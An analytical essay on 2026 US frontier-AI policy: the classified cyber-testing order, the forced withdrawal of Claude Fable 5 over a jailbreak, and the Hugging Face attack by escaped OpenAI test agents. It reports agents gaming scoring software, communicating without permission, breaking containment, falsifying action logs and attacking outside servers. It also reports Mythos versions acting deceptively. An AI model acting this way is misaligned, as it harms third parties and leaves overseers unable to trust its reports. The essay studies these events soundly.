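Trump set out the process in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and to set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

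The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. Trump added that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But other laws still apply, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

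Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", which can happen much earlier than the public release that many summaries cite. If Anthropic had followed this schedule with Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model from about 8 March, 30 days before the first companies did. The period is also "up to" 30 days, with no minimum, so a developer that offered access for one afternoon would arguably have complied.

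Trump did not say what officials should do if they find something alarming. They can share their assessments with the developer "as appropriate" and try to persuade it to wait. Because the tests are classified, outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold makes sense. The government has a good reason for secrecy, since a public list of what it considers dangerous would help attackers. But secrecy also leaves the president dependent on the NSA's account of how well the tests work.

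Other parts of the order also match Bessent's concerns. The Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, was to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA was to help organisations such as community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Officials could therefore describe the order as consistent with their earlier position. Trump opened it by promising not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He had accepted that the government should know what models can do before they reach the market, an idea his administration had dismissed a year earlier, but not that it should decide which ones are released.

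### A developer's restraint as evidence

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview. That makes Anthropic's warning more credible than the executives' forecasts that von der Leyen relied on. A company that only wanted to impress people could have made the same claims and still sold the model.

The restriction also benefited Anthropic by bringing it enormous publicity and giving senior officials a reason to see Amodei during the Pentagon dispute. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," one unnamed official complained to Axios. If the company was short of computing power, as White House officials reportedly suspected, it also gave up fewer sales than it seemed to. A developer can also sincerely overestimate its own model.

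The more often Anthropic would restrict a harmless model, the less its restriction should persuade an official that this one is dangerous. In an invented example, two officials each see a 20% chance that wide release would be seriously dangerous, and both expect Anthropic to restrict a dangerous model 70% of the time. One trusts the company and thinks it would restrict a harmless model 10% of the time. The other shares Sacks's suspicions and thinks it would do so 50% of the time. An independent evaluator then runs a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and the test flags this model.

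| Estimated chance that wide release is dangerous | Trusting official | Suspicious official |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 20% | 20% |
| After Anthropic restricts the model | 64% | 26% |
| After the independent test also flags it | 94% | 76% |

The test persuades both officials, while the company's restraint mostly persuades the one who already trusted it. UK AISI's actual test was weaker than this imaginary one because it did not cover defended networks. It was still evidence that could persuade someone who distrusted Anthropic, and the British institute had no stake in the American dispute.

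### What changed officials' minds

UK AISI's test cannot have been the original cause, because Bessent called in the bankers on the day Anthropic announced the model, before the institute published its results. When officials first acted, their main evidence was Anthropic's briefings and its decision to hold the model back. The test may well have sustained the alarm, particularly among those who suspected a publicity stunt, but no official has publicly credited it with changing the policy.

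In the decision rule, Anthropic's claims lowered *p*, the probability that a general release would turn out acceptably, while the bankers' warnings raised *L*, the loss if it did not. The warnings also turned a general fear of hacking into a specific fear for the payment system, for which Bessent was partly responsible. But the banks' fears cannot explain the timing by themselves. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told an audience in May that cyber had been the bank's biggest risk "for years", according to Fortune (2026). The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's warning made an old fear urgent, and the danger to banks put an influential cabinet member in charge of the response.

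Politics probably made the change easier. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser by early May, and GZERO Media points out that voters were turning against AI over jobs and the energy used by data centres. But neither explains the content of the order Trump signed, which is almost entirely about hacking. An order meant to please those voters would have dealt with employment or electricity bills.

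The officials changed their minds about capability and misuse, but hardly at all about alignment. When Bessent talked about dangers other than hacking, he described someone using biological data to cause something "10 times worse than Covid", which is also a form of misuse. Yet in April Anthropic had published evidence about the model's own conduct. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company's documentation describes earlier versions of Mythos taking reckless, deceptive and unauthorised actions while pursuing tasks users had set.

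The order does not contain the words "alignment" or "safety", and it determines which models it covers by hacking ability alone. A model that hacked poorly but regularly deceived its users would fall below the threshold, and the order would give its developer no reason to show it to anyone.

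## The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

A week after Trump signed the order on testing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department forced the company to take it offline because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Nobody disputed that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but people disagreed about how much that mattered, and officials acted before the disagreement was settled.

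### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, to defend software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and relied on its safeguards to keep the public from using the model's hacking ability. An official who thought those safeguards had failed could conclude that anyone in the world now had the equivalent of Mythos 5.

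The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock nearly everything they block, according to the statement. Anthropic had warned at the launch that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

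### From Amazon's warning to the order

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

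Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release, found the jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

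On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned Amodei to say export controls were coming.

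Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees, so the company cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that when Amodei realised the models would have to go offline, he called Lutnick back, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

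Lutnick had therefore used an export rule to take a product away from Americans too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can use this kind of letter to tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

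### Two accounts of the same day

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. Most of the administration's account comes from unnamed officials and from Sacks, who was still advising the government.

| | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government knew the release date and explicitly approved the release |
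| Evidence | A trusted partner found a jailbreak that gave access to dangerous abilities | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| The order | A last resort after hours of talks | A misunderstanding, imposed with almost no warning |

The two sides' descriptions of Anthropic's response are partly compatible. Amodei evidently declined to withdraw the model. Whether he also refused to fix it depends on what would have counted as a fix. Anthropic and the government later took more than two weeks to agree on improved safeguards. Nobody could have produced them in 90 minutes, so the demand on Friday afternoon to fix or withdraw the model was in effect a demand to withdraw it.

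The administration's complaint that Anthropic dismissed the warning is stronger. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with officials' thinking says the company's initial position was that "this is not a real issue". Anthropic also had information beyond the government's phone calls, because Amazon had told it about the jailbreak directly and it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. But Anthropic may have dismissed the warning because it had read the report and found little in it.

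The claim that the order was a last resort is hard to accept. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter. Officials could have sent Anthropic their evidence in writing, or given it a few days to block the behaviour Amazon had found.

Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Sacks wrote that the model could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes another official as saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a third reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. A better classifier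 would address Sacks's concern but would not strengthen the government's networks. Anthropic could not know what evidence would get the order lifted until officials decided which reason mattered.

### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, belongs to Project Glasswing and develops its own AI models. Amazon stood to lose from a scandal about Fable 5 as an investor and distributor, which made its warning more believable, but it could also gain as a competitor. Bessent could not tell from the warning alone which interest was stronger, or whether either had influenced Jassy.

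Even the origin of the tests is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks. If officials did ask, they were collecting evidence deliberately, which is better than relying on a chance remark in a phone call, but they were asking a company with a stake in the answer.

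The other companies that called may only have been passing on Amazon's discovery, so their calls may have added less evidence than the same number of independent reports. The public accounts do not identify these companies or include what they reported.

Amazon's researchers documented a jailbreak, and Jassy expressed a general concern about frontier models, but neither amounts to a recommendation to withdraw Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. As with the advice Robodebt's ministers received, the version that reached the top of government could easily have been shorter and simpler than the original. Here it also sounded more alarming. The official who explained the order to Axios said that a company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, but the researchers had tested Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, had reached none of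 the abilities unique to Mythos.

### What a single failure proves

The order makes most sense if officials believed that a safeguard that fails once has failed altogether. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials insisted during the talks that Anthropic build safeguards nobody could get past. AI security experts generally think that every current model is open to some jailbreak, so a standard that is reasonable for some devices, such as locks, would take every current model off the market.

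An official also learns little about a safeguard's strength from a single success without knowing how many attempts it took. Suppose hypothetically that a strong safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 different attempts and a weak one stops 900. Testers who make 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of beating the strong safeguard at least once and will almost certainly beat the weak one, so a report of success barely helps an official tell the two apart. A report of success within the first ten attempts is far more informative, because that would happen about 65% of the time with the weak safeguard but only 1% of the time with the strong one.

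Anthropic objected that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But an official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because they were not as capable as Mythos. A jailbreak does matter more when the model behind the safeguards can do more damage. However, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was only months ahead of the trend, so the same standard would soon apply to other developers' models.

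### How severe the jailbreak was

After the order, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring a jailbreak, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find out about it

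The published evidence mostly concerns the first. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and already known. In its 30 June account, it also mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write an equivalent demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable Anthropic model among them.

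Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, since the order had removed its best product while it was preparing to go public, but outside experts broadly agreed with it. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories also argued that other available models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do.

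The comparison is limited to the flaws in Amazon's report, and weaker models may match a strong one on easy problems but not on hard ones. If the same jailbreak also let Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model could find, it would be much more dangerous than the demonstration suggested. Stamos doubted that it could. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says that a user cannot give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He adds that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Trying the jailbreak on hard targets and comparing the results with those of other models would settle the point.

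Officials also needed to know whether anyone else could reproduce the jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the technique worked, and a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Axios did not report the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found something worse than Amazon did.

With Anthropic's criteria, Bessent would have had better questions to ask than whether a jailbreak existed. But a jailbreak that few people could discover scores low on the last criterion, even though a foreign intelligence service might be able to find it. Developers also have an obvious reason to score jailbreaks of their own products leniently, so the government would need its own testers to do the scoring.

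### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

Officials could defend the order without claiming that the jailbreak was serious. They could reverse the withdrawal later, but the harm from stolen data or damaged computers might be permanent. Fable 5 was available to anyone, so if the jailbreak had turned out to be broad, each day of further testing would have given attackers another day to use it.

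Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving a broadly jailbroken model online over a weekend would cause 200 units of harm, and taking it offline would cause its users 3 units. Officials should then withdraw the model whenever they think the chance of a broad jailbreak is above 1.5%. On the Friday evening, an official who had a warning from a credible company and no time to check it might reasonably have put the chance at 5%.

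The same reasoning requires officials to reconsider once they have better evidence. If tests over the weekend reduced the chance to 0.5%, officials should have restored the model on Monday. By Sunday, when the experts sent their open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, according to SC Media, officials had a specific claim about other models to check, and Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington. Fable 5 still stayed offline for almost 19 days. The need to act quickly can justify the first few days, but keeping the model offline after that required evidence that the danger was real.

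The withdrawal also hurt some of the people officials wanted to protect. The letter's signatories argued that security teams needed AI to find and fix software flaws faster than attackers could. They asked for transparent enforcement that gave developers enough time to fix problems (Defense One, 2026).

A drastic response may also make future warnings rarer. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Companies now have a reason to fix flaws in their own models quietly and to report flaws in rivals' models to the White House.

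### How the order came to an end

By 16 June the first talks had ended without agreement. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic's engineers wanted to show that they had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown joined the discussions and went through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists.

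On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which makes sense because the government knew who would use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

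Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though repeated attempts are also easier for Anthropic's monitoring to spot. Fable 5 would have failed again under the standard that a single failure is enough, so officials accepted some rate of failure when they accepted the new classifier.

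The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If, again with invented figures, it checked a million coding requests a day, ten of them attempts at misuse, and wrongly blocked an extra 1% of the harmless ones, it would stop about ten attempts at misuse and interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests. Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and demonstrate the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak unlocked nothing new, the classifier therefore added little security. It helped substantially only if the jailbreak could have got more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's report showed.

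Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary, which favours the company, is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick ordered the withdrawal. This does not necessarily contradict the official who said that CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first changes, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that testers want closed.

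The settlement also covered the company's conduct. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists its terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if it failed. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. On the day of the order, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

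These terms suggest that officials had become more confident in Anthropic as well as in Fable 5. During the dispute, one source told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A company's attitude is relevant to how it will handle the next jailbreak, but it is very weak evidence of how much the last one unlocked. Officials also seemed no less worried about capability, since CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended.

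Lutnick announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Bove took him to mean that the model was aligned with American interests. The wording could at least as well mean that the agencies now agreed with one another, and Axios reports that their heads had approved the changes one by one. Neither reading uses "alignment" in its technical sense. The dispute was about people misusing the model, and no official had claimed that Fable 5 pursued goals its developer did not intend.

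### Control over later releases

Politicians abroad mostly learned from the episode that the US government could switch off a system they depended on. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". The belief that access could be cut off can shape adoption decisions even when opinions of the model stay the same, because a health service has to consider whether a tool will still be available next month as well as whether it works.

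The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied and delayed the full launch. Gold reports that officials made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities, so the government no longer needed evidence of a jailbreak before restricting a release. OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

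*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that by mid-July officials were also choosing who could use the most capable models. Two unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners in restricted-access programmes. The companies had previously drawn up these lists themselves. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary". That may be true in law, since Trump's June order did not authorise mandatory licensing. But Anthropic had lost its two best models for almost three weeks after declining a request to withdraw them, and one person familiar with that dispute had told Axios that companies would not defy the White House again.

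## Rogue AI agents and the White House accord, July to December 2026

In July 2026, a month after the withdrawal of Fable 5, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The officials who withdrew Fable 5 had feared that people would misuse it. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack another company, so the attack was evidence about alignment rather than misuse. By the end of September, President Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development and signed a voluntary accord under which AI companies would police themselves.

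### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises to measure their capability, and meant them to work separately and without general access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found ways to communicate and get online, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

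OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

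Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve, so they looked for a way to trick the scoring software. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. The attack would not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the software did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

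### Misalignment or poor containment

An agent that knowingly abandons its task to attack another company is misaligned in the technical sense. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI names four patterns behind it: agents cheated to get better scores, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's training may have made the cheating worse, because some agents had been rewarded for answers they got by breaking the rules.

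The agents' written reasoning is important evidence because it shows that they knew they had crossed a line. A few agents recognised the line and refused to take part. The agents that did take part behaved worse because they knew software would score them, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested.

There is little sign that the agents had goals beyond the exercises. At least 20% of them showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified entries. Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents explained their reasons, their stated aim was to deceive the scoring software rather than people. This offers officials only limited reassurance, because a falsified record will also mislead anyone who later inspects it.

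Poor containment explains much of the damage. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products and without the monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning. The company says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well they would have worked, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve them for its investigation.

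The exercises also encouraged misbehaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. Few organisations would give an assistant an impossible job and let it keep trying for days.

In later tests, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but the remaining risk to the public depends on how often the agents misbehave without these safeguards. If an agent without them attacked an outside system in one of every 100 difficult tasks, a hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to one in 10,000. A company running a million such tasks a day would still have to stop 100 attacks daily. OpenAI also measured the reduction on the same kind of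 hacking exercise, so the result may not apply to other work.

Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the agents were willing to do. It is unclear how common that willingness is. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the others' messages, so their failure to join the attack is weak evidence about their alignment. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active in the exchange when the attack began soon took part, but their situation was unusual.

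The outside investigation could not settle the question. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. A minister deciding whether to trust the company's next model would want answers to all three. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

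The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings. According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent inquiries into such incidents and their causes shortly before this investigation began, and had acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

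### How late officials can learn

OpenAI's own staff saw early signs of trouble but did not act on them in time.

| Event | When agents acted | When OpenAI noticed | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | From May | Late May | August |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| An agent opens non-public Medicare files in Australia | June | August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government |

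In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. If a minister had asked that week whether OpenAI's agents were under control, the company's chief executive could have sincerely but wrongly said yes.

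The Australian government took longer to learn of the Medicare incident. In June, an OpenAI agent opened some non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, at least a month later, and told the government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days. A law requiring immediate notification could have shortened only the second delay, and OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better to shorten the first.

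With Robodebt, Australian officials had the evidence from the beginning and kept it from ministers, whereas this time the government had no evidence to pass on. The dates also do not show how serious the agent's misalignment was, because an agent may open a file after being told not to or because nobody gave it any instruction.

Governments have no quick way to warn each other either. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it was still not operating in mid-November, and the two countries relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. An agent's attack on a foreign network could look like the work of a foreign government, so a delay of weeks in reporting it could be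 dangerous.

### Warnings and the president's reply

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate globally. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed him. Amodei's call has some credibility because a slowdown could reduce his company's sales, though a coordinated one would also hold back its rivals.

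Members of Congress heard similar warnings from people outside the companies. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton briefed them in mid-September at a closed session that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the planned speakers also included Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. She could tell legislators what she had seen in the agents' records, which is better evidence about these agents than a general prediction of danger.

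Trump rejected the calls for new limits. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed them on "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

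A president has some value as a guardrail. An elected leader answers to voters, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 had shown that Trump's administration could take a model off the market within about a day of a warning. But that warning came from Amazon, and a president's intelligence cannot replace information about the system. Under the decision rule, even a brilliant president who starts with *p* at 0.80 will stay there without new evidence.

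AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) summarises two of his reasons for resisting regulation: a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, and federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. The first is about *D*, the loss from waiting, and could be right even if the agents are badly misaligned. The second does not address the attack on Hugging Face, which no criminal directed. Prosecutors cannot deter an agent, though they could pursue a negligent company afterwards, which might make its managers more careful.

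### Who advises the president

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. Clayton, a lawyer who formerly headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP. The other members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who wrote the assessment of Anthropic that a federal judge attributed to a misunderstanding of the technology. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, who had both responded to warnings about Mythos in the spring. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

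AFP also reported that Trump still took advice on AI from David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser, and from Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies expand, so Huang had a commercial interest in rapid development.

KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says that Sacks supported the idea of a slowdown but told the companies' leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He had a point, since OpenAI had paused some of its training in August without a government order. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

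Clayton opposes a pause because other countries would continue to develop AI. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the US deal with AI's dangers. A lead could give American companies time to test their models more carefully, but they would have to use it for that. Being ahead did not stop one of the leading American companies from losing control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

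These appointments and interviews show whose advice Trump can draw on and what some of those people say in public, but not what anyone has told him in private or what he believes about alignment. A president may also call a warning a hoax to reassure voters or investors, and Trump signed an agreement on the same subject the same month.

### What the companies promised

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They promised four layers of control. On 3 December they met members of the Super Intelligence Force and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

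| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capability and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
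| Independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The accord deals with alignment much more directly than Trump's June order on testing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which the signatories promise controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", which is close to the technical definition of alignment. They also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Despite his remarks about hoaxes, Trump had therefore signed a document that treats misaligned behaviour as a real problem.

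The companies' promises are voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law as the technology develops.

The December and January deadlines are all for setting up the controls, not for finishing an audit or correcting faults. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and its board committee meets on 31 January, the auditor will have had at most a month to examine very complex software. The first review may confirm little more than that the company has appointed the right people.

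### Arguments over self-policing

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident that AI will work as intended. The lawyers writing for Mondaq also see value in the audits, because detailed government rules on safeguards could soon be out of date and managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Banks and other regulated businesses have long used outside auditors for the latter reason.

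The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some support to this view. OpenAI let outsiders in, brought them back twice when they needed more data, and allowed them to publish unwelcome findings. But it chose the dates they could examine, agreed on which questions they would answer, and could have refused to admit them. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and stop using them.

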